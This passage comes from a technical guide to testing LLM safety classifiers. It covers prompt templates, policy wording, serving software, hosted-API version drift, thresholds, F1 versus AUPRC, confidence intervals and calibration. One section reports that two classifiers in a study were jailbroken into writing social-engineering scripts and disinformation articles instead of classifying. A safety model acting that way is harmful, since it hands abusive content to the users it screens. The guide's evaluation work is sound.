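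In April 2024, MarktHart reported in *Given example code results in S1* that the published example code for Llama Guard 2 labelled a safe conversation S1, the code for violent crimes. The maintainers reproduced the error and traced it to the way the example built the input prompt. A second example, in a separate code repository, worked correctly. Hugging Face staff fixed the faulty example on 19 April, apparently with the one-line change that pcuenq proposed in *template-format*. Testers who downloaded the model before and after the fix could therefore have got different verdicts from the same weights.

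ShieldGemma's template has changed too. *Add chat template* (Rocketknight1) introduced a template that takes the policy as a separate argument. *Allow passing guideline as a system message instead* (Rocketknight1, 2024) later added the option of supplying the policy in a system message. Code that uses this option may fail, or leave out the policy, with an older copy of the files.

Some classifiers need no chat template. WildGuard has its own instruction text with slots for the messages, and Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library sends that text to the model as written. Adding a chat template would wrap the instructions a second time.

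The best check is to print the complete text that reaches the model for one item and compare it with the developer's documentation. The tester should then run about twenty messages whose correct labels are obvious. If the classifier labels "What's a good name for a cat?" as violent crime, the tester should suspect the template first.

A classifier's name can also be misleading about which model was tested. Richard Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tests ten classifiers, including a "LlamaGuard-7B" that a community account uploaded. It caught only 4.5% of the harmful prompts, but we can infer little about Meta's original model from that result unless someone confirms that the weights match.

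### Swapping the templates

Young also tested the effect of the template directly by running five classifiers on 1,445 prompts with seven templates, one from each of six classifier families and a minimal generic one. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Classifier | Own template | Lowest of seven | Highest of seven | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 1.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 1.2 |
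| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.2 | 59.1 | 62.4 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 60.4 | 54.3 | 61.1 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.2 | 48.6 | 69.3 | 20.7 |

No classifier did best with its own template, and the two strongest did worst with theirs. Qwen3Guard's scores varied little between templates, which Young interprets as a sign that it understands harm instead of matching patterns in the prompt. Another possible explanation is that the model received Qwen's instructions every time. Qwen3Guard's chat template already contains its classification instructions, so this would have happened if Young's code always applied that template and put the other templates' text inside it.

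A range of 1.0 points is also close to the noise. Young's main experiment used the same prompts and each classifier's own template, but its accuracies differ from those in the table by 0.1 to 0.8 points.

ShieldGemma's 20.7-point range across templates is much too large to be noise, but it is hard to interpret because it is a range in accuracy. By Young's totals, 935 of the 1,445 prompts are harmful, so flagging everything would score 64.7%, which is higher than three of the five classifiers scored with their own templates. In the main experiment, ShieldGemma 2B caught only 44.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 94.3% of harmless ones. A template that made it flag more often would raise its accuracy, even if it became no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Publishing recall and the false positive rate for each template would show how much of the range came from more frequent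 flagging.

Young concludes that classifiers which tolerate different templates also tend to be more accurate. The evidence is that two strong classifiers had small ranges across templates and three weak ones had larger ranges. Among the weak ones the pattern reverses, since ShieldGemma 2B had the largest range but was the most accurate of the three in the main experiment.

### When a classifier answers the message

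In Young's main experiment, two classifiers sometimes wrote the harmful content a prompt had asked for. Nemotron Safety Guard did this in 13.6% of its outputs and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. This content included social engineering scripts and finished disinformation articles. Young calls this a "helpful mode" jailbreak and suggests that the models had reverted to behavior from their earlier training as assistants.

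That explanation is plausible, but a template fault could have the same effect. According to NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, the company built the classifier by adding a small set of trained weights to Llama 3.1 Instruct, a general chatbot. NVIDIA's documented prompt puts the user's message inside a longer instruction, between markers for the start and end of the conversation. Young describes using system prompts, instructions that come before the conversation. If the message then arrived as an ordinary user's turn, the input would have looked like a chat, and the model may have answered the message instead of classifying it.

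A tester can separate the two explanations by sending harmless requests. If the classifier responds to a request for a pancake recipe with a recipe, it probably has the wrong template. If it classifies plain requests correctly and answers only certain jailbreaks instead of classifying them, those jailbreaks are probably overriding its instructions, which is a real weakness that an operator needs to know about.

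### The policy and the response slot

A tester may use the right template but fill it with the wrong text. Google words ShieldGemma's rules differently for judging a prompt alone and for judging a prompt with its response. AmenRa pointed out in *Policy rules definition* that the technical report and model card gave only the hate speech rule, and Google then added the rest to the model cards. Anyone who tested the other harm types before Google did so had to write the rules themselves.

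Putting several rules in one prompt can also cause problems. When Machlovi and colleagues gave ShieldGemma a combined policy, its scores got worse and its confidence was low on every text. Google asks ShieldGemma about one harm type at a time. This takes several passes per message, but it matches the kind of question the model was trained on.

Many templates also have a slot for the chatbot's response. For Llama Guard, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* requires the tester to leave the response out when judging a prompt and to include both messages when judging a response. It is easy to include the response in a prompt test by mistake when a dataset, such as WildGuardTest, stores prompts and responses together. The classifier may then judge the response instead of the prompt. If it does, it will label harmful prompts safe when the chatbot refused them, and recall will be much lower on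 refused prompts than on answered ones. Placeholder text such as "N/A" is also risky because the classifier may read it as the chatbot's reply.

### Four ways to prompt a classifier

In 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested a range of classifiers on prompts only, leaving any response slot empty. It followed each developer's documentation for running its model, which led to four kinds of prompt.

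| Kind of prompt | Who wrote the instructions | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Native template | The developer, inside the model's chat template or hosted service | Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and 4, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 Content Safety, OpenAI's moderation service |
| Vendor template | The developer, in its documentation | WildGuard, Nemotron Safety Guard 8B, Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B |
| Evaluator-written policy | Artificial Analysis, within the format the developer specifies | gpt-oss-safeguard (two sizes), Granite Guardian 4.1, ShieldGemma 9B |
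| Evaluator-written classifier prompt | Artificial Analysis | gpt-oss (two sizes) |

Two careful testers using a native or vendor template should send nearly the same text. The wording of the other two kinds of prompt would vary more between testers, so scores from those prompts partly measure how well Artificial Analysis wrote the instructions and how closely the instructions happen to fit each dataset's labels.

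The three policies it wrote are not equivalent.

| Classifier | Jailbreak attempts | Sexual content | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Not mentioned | Unsafe if it involves minors or is non-consensual or exploitative | Six |
| Granite Guardian | Unsafe | Sexual exploitation is unsafe | None |
| ShieldGemma | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |

ToxicChat, one of the three test sets, labels jailbreaking separately from toxicity. Granite Guardian was instructed to flag jailbreaks, so it could lose points there for flagging one that wasn't toxic. gpt-oss-safeguard had no such instruction. ShieldGemma received a single broad rule that went beyond its four standard harm types. Machlovi and colleagues got low-confidence scores with this kind of prompt.

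The prompt for the general-purpose gpt-oss models contains even less guidance. It includes a question about whether a guardrail should block the content and an output format, but no definition of unsafe content. A gap between gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard would therefore reflect both OpenAI's extra training and gpt-oss-safeguard's much fuller prompt. Artificial Analysis presents the gpt-oss results as exploratory for this reason.

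The 21-point F1 gap between Reflection's and OpenAI's tests of the bigger gpt-oss-safeguard model suggests that wording can have a large effect. A tester who has to write a policy could write three before seeing any scores, run them all and report the spread. Artificial Analysis published its prompts in full, so others can at least repeat its run or try a different wording.

### Numerical precision and serving software

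Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number in the model. Of the two common 16-bit formats, float16 keeps more significant digits and bfloat16 covers a wider range of values. Google's *shieldgemma-2b* loads the model in bfloat16. The version of ShieldGemma 9B that Ollama distributes for personal computers uses a format of roughly 4 bits, so two people can both report testing "ShieldGemma 9B" even though the numbers stored in their models differ.

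Rounding usually matters only for messages near the boundary between safe and unsafe. In MarktHart's report, the faulty Llama Guard 2 code gave the correct verdict at float16. The bad prompt had presumably moved the score close to the boundary, so a small numerical difference was enough to change the verdict. A tester who started with float16 would have seen the correct verdict and might never have checked the template.

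The serving software, which loads the model and handles requests, can make a larger difference. In *Cannot produce correct output for images Llama Guard 3 11B vision*, a user reports that the classifier flagged certain images when run locally but, with identical prompts, labelled everything safe on another serving engine. Another user guessed that the engine lacked the code to process images for this model. If a classifier always gives the same verdict, that is a strong sign of this kind of fault. Subtler faults are easier to find by running a few hundred messages on both systems and counting the verdicts that differ.

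### Sampling settings

At temperature 0 a language model always outputs the most likely next token, while at higher temperatures it picks at random, with odds that depend on the temperature:

chance of picking a token ∝ p^(1/T)

Here p is the token's original probability and T is the temperature. Young used a temperature of 0.1, which is low but still lets the output vary. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.55 and "safe" 0.45, it will output "safe" about 12% of the time. At 0.60 and 0.40, the figure falls to 1.7%. Only close calls change between runs, but a tester has no reason to accept this noise when temperature 0 is available, as it was for the self-hosted models in Artificial Analysis's study.

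The limit on output length matters for models that reason before giving a verdict. Young allowed 128 tokens, which is enough for a short label but possibly not for a paragraph of reasoning followed by the label. Outputs that stop mid-sentence, often on the hardest messages, are a sign that the limit is too low. Artificial Analysis set a separate limit for each model and reported results for reasoning and non-reasoning modes separately.

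### Parsing the output

The parser is the code that turns the model's output into a label. A parser that searches for the word "safe" will also find it inside "unsafe". WildGuard's output also includes whether the chatbot refused, so a parser that looks for any "yes" would flag a harmless request if the chatbot had refused it. Artificial Analysis used only WildGuard's label for the request.

Reading token probabilities instead of text avoids some of these problems, but the code has to read the right token. *Tutorial*, a Hugging Face guide to using Llama Guard 3 as a classifier, explains that the model outputs whitespace before its verdict. The first Llama Guard's first token is its verdict, so code written for that model would read Llama Guard 3's probability of "unsafe" one token too early and find tiny values for almost every message. The guide adds the whitespace to the end of the prompt,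 so that the next token has to be the verdict.

#### Outputs with no readable verdict

Some outputs may contain no verdict, however good the parser is. In Young's template experiment, 13 to 21% of Nemotron's outputs had none. The tester has to decide how to count these outputs, and that choice can matter more than anything else in the run.

In Young's results, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and wrongly allowed 12.5%, which leaves 37.6% with neither verdict. The same calculation leaves 8.6% of harmless prompts without a verdict, or about 27% of all outputs together. These are all counted as errors in the published accuracy of 55.5%. The other figures below are calculated from Young's rates.

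| How to count an unreadable output | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As an error | 55.5% |
| As "safe" | 58.5% |
| Leave it out | 76.4% |
| As "unsafe" | 79.8% |

None of these rules is wrong in itself. Counting unreadable outputs as unsafe suits a product that blocks a message whenever the check fails, as Mozilla.ai's wrapper for WildGuard does. Counting them as safe suits a product that lets such messages through. Counting them as errors, as Reflection's team did, is strict but prevents a broken classifier from gaining points by accident. Leaving them out is the hardest to defend, because the classifier may fail mostly on difficult messages.

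Whichever rule the tester picks, they should report the share of unreadable outputs next to the score, separately for harmful and harmless messages. If the share is above one or two percent, the tester should read some of the outputs and look for a fault in the template or parser before publishing anything.

### Hosted services that change

A tester who downloads a classifier can keep the exact files, but a hosted service may score the same request differently after the provider replaces the model.

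Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues measured how scores change between versions of Google's Perspective service in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. When they rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number of prompts rated toxic fell by roughly half, and only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic. They also rescored texts that 37 language models had written for HELM, a public benchmark. HELM's maintainers had added models over several months and kept each one's original scores, so the leaderboard mixed results from different versions of Perspective. Rescoring changed the toxicity figures of only 13 models, but this caused 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd with the same output.

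In another comparison, a published method for making language models less toxic had its average worst-case toxicity score fall from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain such a large change. Google had warned users that it could not notify them of every update.

Combining old and new scores causes another error. Researchers often kept the published labels that sorted prompts into toxic and non-toxic, and rescored only the models' replies. This made the models look less toxic than when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, probably because the newer version of the classifier scored many of the "toxic" prompts as mild, and mild prompts lead to milder replies.

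Perspective's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it. After that, nobody will be able to rescore texts with it. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, and they have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use those scores to study one late version of Perspective, but not to recover the versions behind older results. Hartmann and colleagues also note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. A long message with the harmful part at the end would have looked safe, and the documentation didn't mention the limit.

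#### Which services offer fixed versions

Some current services let customers choose a version, but the version number does not always fix the model.

| Service | Can the tester fix the version? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Yes, with the dated snapshot omni-moderation-2024-09-26 |
| Mistral moderation | Dated names exist, but Mistral retires old ones |
| Google Cloud text moderation | The caller can choose model version 1 or 2 |
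| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | The settings have versions, but the models behind them update automatically |
| Azure OpenAI content filter | No public list of changes, according to a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's forum |

OpenAI's arrangement is the most useful for testing. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* lists the snapshot alongside a "latest" name, which currently points to the same model. The two should give the same results today, but only the snapshot should still give them after the next upgrade. Testers need to check which name their software requests, because some tools, such as Mozilla.ai's library, use "latest" by default, according to the library's *OpenAI Moderation* page. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) is dated June 2026, but the scores it reports for the snapshot come from the model's release in September 2024.

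A dated model name helps only while the provider keeps that model available. According to Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, the company deprecated its November 2024 model on 31 March 2026 in favour of a March 2026 one. The new model separates "dangerous" and "criminal", which used to be one category, and adds jailbreaking. A parser that looks for the old combined category would find nothing. Mistral also warns that it intends to keep improving the model behind the service, so the model behind a dated name may still change.

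Google Cloud's *Class ModelVersion (2.17.2)* lists version 1 as the default, so a tester who doesn't specify a version gets the older model. The reference contains no guarantee that Google will leave either version unchanged.

Amazon's version numbers are the easiest to misread because two runs with the same guardrail version can use different classifiers. A customer saves a guardrail's filters and thresholds as a numbered version and includes that number in each request. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that AWS periodically updates the underlying models and applies the updates automatically.

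The evidence for Azure is weaker. *Updates to content filtering* (Donoher, 2025) describes a prompt that triggered the self-harm filter about 60% of the time in July and not at all a few weeks later, with the same settings. This is one customer's experience, and Microsoft did not confirm a change.

A single tester using a service with no fixed version can also follow Pozzobon and colleagues' advice for benchmarks, which is to keep a control set of messages and rescore it at every test. If the control scores change, the tester needs to rerun the earlier tests before comparing their results with the latest ones.

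### The minimum record

Published tests often leave out details needed to repeat them. Mozilla.ai's results for WildGuard give the version of the testing software but list every dataset's revision as "unspecified". The sources in Young's dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445, so a reader can't tell which 100 to leave out.

A usable record fits on one page. The entries below are for an invented test of ShieldGemma 2B on prompts.

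| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and revision | google/shieldgemma-2b, with the full commit hash |
| Template | The chat template from that commit, plus the complete input text for one item |
| Policy | Google's four prompt-only rules, one per question, copied in full |
| Response slot | No response supplied |
| Precision and hardware | bfloat16, with the GPU model |
| Software | Version numbers of the serving engine and main libraries |
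| Sampling | None; one pass per rule, reading the "Yes" and "No" probabilities |
| Parser | P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), taking the highest of the four |
| Unreadable or shortened items | Number of messages too long for the model, and how they counted |
| Data | Dataset release, split, item count and label mapping |
| Date | Day of the run |

If a model writes its verdict as text, the sampling entry should give the temperature, output limit and reasoning mode, and the parser entry should include the parser's code and its rule for outputs it can't read. For a hosted service, the exact model name used in the request and the scores on the control set replace the commit hash and hardware.

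The tester should also save the raw output for every item, which takes little space. Another person can then correct a parsing mistake or apply a different rule for unreadable outputs without rerunning the model, even after the provider has withdrawn it.

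## Turning outputs into a number: thresholds, class balance and uncertainty

Once every message has a score, the tester has to choose a threshold, a metric and a way of averaging. Any of these choices can change the result by several points, which is often more than the gap between two classifiers in a published ranking.

### Four ways to set a threshold

| Threshold | Does it use the test set's labels? |
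|---|---|
| The classifier's own verdict | No |
| A fixed value, usually 0.5 | No |
| A value tuned on separate labelled data | No |
| The value that gives the highest F1 on the test set | Yes |

A classifier that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" normally outputs the more likely word, which is the same as using a threshold of 0.5.

A fixed threshold of 0.5 treats all classifiers alike, but it can give a low F1 to a classifier that ranks responses well. *Safety Reconstructed* used 0.5 for every model, including on SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot responses of which about half are unsafe. On that set, the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma has a higher AUPRC than the 9-billion version (90.9 against 88.4, out of 100) but a much lower F1 (26.2 against 62.7). The smaller model mostly ranks unsafe responses above safe ones, but it rarely scores the unsafe ones above 0.5. Flagging every response would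 give an F1 of about 67, so a lower threshold would greatly raise the smaller model's F1.

Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 on the test set avoids that problem, but it favours the classifier because the tester uses the test labels to choose. This corrects for any difference in strictness between the classifier and the labellers, and an operator without labelled messages can't make that correction. The resulting score also benefits from luck, especially when the test set contains few unsafe messages.

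Google's *ShieldGemma* paper uses this method, reporting "optimal F1" for models that provide probabilities and ordinary F1 for models that give only a verdict. On Google's own test prompts, the scores for ShieldGemma, GPT-4 and OpenAI's moderation service therefore use each model's best threshold, while WildGuard's score does not. For the public test sets, Google didn't state the thresholds behind the competitors' scores it copied from earlier papers.

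At least one copied score doesn't fit the table's heading. OpenAI's service has an F1 of 0.254 and an AUPRC of 0.588 on ToxicChat, but a classifier whose best F1 is 0.254 can't have an AUPRC above about 0.32. Either the F1 was measured at a fixed threshold, or the two scores come from different versions of the service or the data.

This affects one of Google's main claims, that the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma beats WildGuard by 4.3 F1 points on average over ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set. In *Safety Reconstructed*, with both models at a threshold of 0.5, the lead is 2.0 points.

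The comparison with Llama Guard changes even more, because ShieldGemma loses its lead. Google's table gives ShieldGemma 0.694 on ToxicChat and Llama Guard 0.616. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran both models and measured how many unsafe prompts each one caught when 5% of safe prompts were wrongly flagged. Llama Guard caught 74.0% and ShieldGemma 72.1%, which works out to F1 scores of about 0.71 and 0.70. These thresholds also come from the test set, but they were set the same way for both models.

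The third method is best for a product. The operator labels a sample of its own traffic, picks the threshold that gives a tolerable false positive rate, and measures recall on other messages. The sample has to be fairly large, because if 10 of 1,000 safe messages raise false alarms, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate can also reveal weaknesses that are not visible in F1. On the prompts in Aegis 2.0, WildGuard has an F1 of 80.8, close to the 83.7 of ExpGuard, the classifier that Choi and colleagues built. But WildGuard wrongly flags 41% of the safe prompts. At a 5% false positive rate, WildGuard catches 11% of the unsafe prompts and ExpGuard catches 61%.

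### How the share of unsafe messages changes the score

Suppose a share π of the messages is unsafe, and a classifier has recall r and false positive rate f. Out of all messages, it correctly flags πr and wrongly flags (1 − π)f. Therefore:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

F1 = 2πr / (π(1 + r) + (1 − π)f)

The classifier has the same r (0.80) and f (0.05) in every row of this table, and only the mix of messages changes.

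| Share unsafe | Precision | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 7% (all of ToxicChat) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 12.7% (ToxicChat's human-labelled test items) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

AUPRC also depends on the base rate π. At any given threshold, a classifier that gives random scores flags the same share q of unsafe and safe messages. Its precision is πq / (πq + (1 − π)q), which simplifies to π. The precision-recall curve is therefore a flat line at height π, and the area under it is π. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because a random classifier gets 0.5 at any base rate.

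Llama Guard's AUPRC on Meta's own prompts is 0.945, compared with about 0.48 for a random classifier, since nearly half of those prompts are unsafe. Its AUPRC on ToxicChat is 0.626, compared with 0.07 for a random classifier, or 0.127 if the test covered only human-labelled items.

Assuming that the scores of safe and unsafe messages follow bell curves of equal width gives a rough estimate of how much of the fall comes from class balance. A classifier with an AUPRC of 0.945 when 48% of messages are unsafe would then have about 0.71 when 7% are, or 0.79 when 12.7% are. On that assumption, between half and three-quarters of Llama Guard's fall would have happened even if it ranked ToxicChat's messages as well as it ranked Meta's.

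To compare scores across datasets, a tester can use recall and the false positive rate, or use the formula above to recalculate F1 at the same base rate for each dataset.

### How averaging can change a ranking

LLaDA-Guard, the classifier introduced in *Safety Reconstructed*, ranks first in that paper by average F1. It hides some of a message's words and measures how well a language model can restore them when told that the message is unsafe, and again when told that it is safe. The score is the difference:

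s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

A positive score means "unsafe". The paper reports an average F1 of 84.91 for LLaDA-Guard and 84.83 for WildGuard. The sizes below are the usual ones for these test sets.

| Test set | Items | LLaDA-Guard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 2,853 | 77.55 | 70.60 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 1,680 | 75.13 | 72.58 |
| XSTest, prompts | 450 | 88.77 | 94.55 |
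| SafeRLHF | 1,000 | 93.01 | 92.41 |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 82.19 | 84.09 |
| XSTest, responses | 446 | 92.81 | 94.74 |
| Average, equal weight per dataset | | 84.91 | 84.83 |
| Average, weighted by items | | 81.5 | 79.9 |
| Average without ToxicChat | | 86.38 | 87.67 |

LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard each score higher on three datasets. Weighting the datasets by number of items widens LLaDA-Guard's lead to 1.6 points, because ToxicChat is large. If ToxicChat is left out, WildGuard leads by 1.3 points. WildGuard is very slightly ahead on average AUPRC, at 92.73 against 92.66, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard beats both with 94.06. Qwen3Guard's average F1 is only 82.75, partly because the test used strict mode throughout, which flags too many items when measured against ToxicChat's labels.

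An average that weights datasets equally measures performance across varied conditions, while one that weights them by number of items measures performance on the pooled messages. Neither matches a particular product's traffic, so the separate scores for each dataset are more useful than any average.

A tester can also use macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the safe and unsafe classes. It gives the safe class equal weight, so it penalises false alarms more than ordinary F1 does. The two metrics rank two models differently on Hu's *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark from July 2026 with about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, wrongly flags 85% of harmless items and misses 8% of harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flags 10% and misses 54%. Llama has the higher F1 on the unsafe class, at about 0.67 to OLMo's 0.59, though flagging every item would also score about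 0.67. OLMo scores higher on macro F1, at 0.64 to Llama's 0.44.

### How uncertain a score is

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. For recall, the approximate 95% confidence interval is:

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

Here n is the number of unsafe messages. With a recall of 0.80, the margin is about 4 points on ToxicChat's 362 unsafe test messages and 9 points on the 78 unsafe responses in XSTest.

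There is no equally simple formula for the uncertainty in F1, so testers often use the bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size at random from the original, allowing the same item to appear more than once, and recalculate F1. After repeating this a few thousand times, they use the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two classifiers, they score both on each redrawn set and record the difference. This is more precise than comparing two separate intervals, because both scores tend to rise when a redrawn set happens to be easy, so the difference between them varies less.

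McNemar's test also uses the fact that both classifiers judged the same items. It ignores items that both got right or both got wrong:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of items that only the first classifier got right, and c is the number that only the second got right. A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the first classifier gets 870 of 1,000 messages right and the second gets 850. If b is 30 and c is 10, χ² is 10, which is strong evidence of a real difference. If b is 100 and c is 80, the gap in accuracy is the same but χ² is only 2.2. When b and c are small, an exact binomial test is safer. McNemar's test compares accuracy, so the bootstrap is still needed to compare F1 scores.

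#### A lead of 0.08 points

*Safety Reconstructed* gives no confidence intervals for its ranking. The published scores and usual test-set sizes imply a 95% margin of roughly 1.2 points for each average. The margin for the difference depends on how often the two classifiers fail on the same messages. Even if their errors were very strongly correlated, at 0.9, that margin would be about 0.5 points, six times LLaDA-Guard's lead, so the two are statistically tied on this test.

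LLaDA-Guard also chooses at random which words to hide, making three selections per label by default. Its score can therefore change slightly between runs with the same weights.

Other differences in the paper are large enough to matter. PHTest consists of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard correctly allowed 87.9% of them, compared with 77.0% for WildGuard. This result gives an operator worried about false alarms a better reason to choose LLaDA-Guard than its average F1 does, although Llama Guard 3 correctly allowed even more, at 94.8%.

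The developers also asked LLaDA-Guard for a direct verdict, using the same weights. Direct verdicts had an average F1 of 79.2 on five test sets, compared with 83.3 for the word-restoring method. (The published table misprints two entries, but these averages follow from the differences it lists.) The gap is too large to be noise, but it doesn't prove that restoring words is better in general, because the developers had trained those weights to restore words and not to give verdicts.

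#### Variation between training runs

A number called the seed controls the random choices made in training a classifier, such as the order of the examples. Choi and colleagues trained ExpGuard, a classifier for financial, medical and legal messages, three times with different seeds. ExpGuardTest is their own test set for those subjects. The figures are F1 scores, with WildGuard's for comparison.

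| Model | Public sets, prompts | ExpGuardTest, prompts | Public sets, responses | ExpGuardTest, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard, run 1 | 85.7 | 93.3 | 78.5 | 92.7 |
| ExpGuard, run 2 | 85.0 | 93.3 | 78.8 | 91.4 |
| ExpGuard, run 3 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| WildGuard | 84.2 | 84.4 | 78.8 | 77.4 |

The ExpGuard paper's main results come from run 1. On public prompt sets, ExpGuard beats WildGuard by 1.5 points in that run but by only 0.8 in run 2. On public response sets, WildGuard is either slightly ahead or level. ExpGuard leads on its own test set in all three runs, but that test is in-distribution.

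Three runs are too few to estimate the variation well, and WildGuard has only one published version here. Still, a range of 1.9 points on the same responses suggests that a one-point gain from a new training method could be due to chance. Seeds matter less to an operator, who downloads one fixed set of weights and only needs to know how that version performs.

### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

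A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the messages it rates 80% likely to be unsafe are in fact unsafe. Calibration matters to an operator who blocks messages above a certain probability or sends uncertain ones to a human reviewer. F1 and AUPRC don't measure calibration. Halving every score from a calibrated classifier would make its probabilities wrong but leave its AUPRC unchanged.

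The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the label that the classifier chose, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Suppose 100 verdicts have a confidence of 95% and 80 are right, while another 100 have a confidence of 60% and 55 are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the ECE is 10%. A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. One that gave every message a 7% chance of being unsafe would be perfectly calibrated on data with 7% unsafe messages, but would never flag anything.

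#### Nine classifiers on 12 benchmarks

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the ECE of nine classifiers on 12 public benchmarks. The table gives average ECEs, in percent, over the 11 benchmarks other than the one that contains jailbreaks.

| Classifier | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.8 |
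| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 24.0 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0 | 19.4 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7 | 26.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 23.2 |
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 22.7 |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4 |
| HarmBench's Mistral classifier | – | 17.8 |
| HarmBench's Llama classifier | – | 28.0 |

Liu and colleagues call calibration poor when the error is above 10%, and all of the averages exceed that level. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts on WildGuard's test prompts with more than 90% confidence, and the team concludes that safety classifiers tend to be overconfident.

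Their results for WildGuard on HarmBench's jailbreak prompts, an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, need a different explanation. If all of those prompts count as harmful, that F1 means WildGuard misclassified about 13% of them. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate, so at least 21 points must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. This underconfidence is still a calibration failure, but it is less dangerous than missing attacks with high confidence.

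The reported error also varies between papers. For WildGuard on OpenAI's moderation set, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 33.8%, *Safety Reconstructed* 20.6% and Choi and colleagues 17.4%. Differences in the number of bins, the prompt and the way the code extracts a probability could all contribute. All three papers find WildGuard poorly calibrated on this dataset, but comparing ECEs from different papers is unreliable.

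Liu and colleagues also found that some response scores depend heavily on the user's prompt. They replaced chatbot responses with a single space, which should be harmless whatever the user asked. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank response an average 63% chance of being safe after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones. *Safety Reconstructed* reports a similar test with 250 real, safe responses. Moving them from safe prompts to unsafe ones raised the share flagged by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The share didn't change for ShieldGemma, which has a separate template for responses.

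LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE in that paper, at 8.8%, followed by Llama Guard 3 at 9.5%. Llama Guard 3 was much better calibrated than LLaDA-Guard on OpenAI's set (7% against 16%) but much worse on BeaverTails (27% against 14%).

#### Correcting the probabilities

Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, uses the same temperature T as ShieldGemma's score formula. The tester chooses T using labelled data, and an overconfident classifier needs a T above 1. Temperature scaling does not change any verdicts when the threshold is 0.5.

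Two teams got very different results from temperature scaling. Liu and colleagues chose the temperature T on XSTest and applied it to other datasets. Average ECE usually fell by less than 4 points, and it rose for MD-Judge. They also tried contextual calibration, which estimates a classifier's bias from its output on a blank message. This helped most classifiers on prompts but raised WildGuard's average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%.

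Hu tested six general-purpose models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, whose ECE ranged from 12.6% to 36.8%. Temperature scaling cut each model's ECE to between about a sixth and a third of its original value. Hu chose T using half of the pooled items and tested on the other half, so both halves had the same mix of sources. The studies also used different models, but the results suggest that an operator should choose T using its own traffic rather than a public dataset.

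The four safety classifiers in Safety-Flag were better calibrated than the general-purpose models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 13% against 20.5% when Hu left out benchmarks that overlapped with the classifiers' training data. The classifiers also raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy in this test covered only four types of harm, so many of its misses may be correct under that policy.

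A well-calibrated model can still work poorly with human review. OLMo had the second-lowest ECE of the six general-purpose models, at 12.7%. But when Hu removed the half of the items OLMo was least confident about, as if for human review, its error rate on the rest was still 24.7%. Gemma-2-9B had a higher ECE, but the same step reduced its error rate from 17.3% to 8.4%, because its mistakes were concentrated among its least confident verdicts. Temperature scaling can't improve these results because it doesn't change which items a model is least confident about.

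#### When harmful messages are rare

Probabilities calibrated on a balanced test set will be too high for most real traffic. If safe and unsafe messages otherwise look the same as in the test, the correction is:

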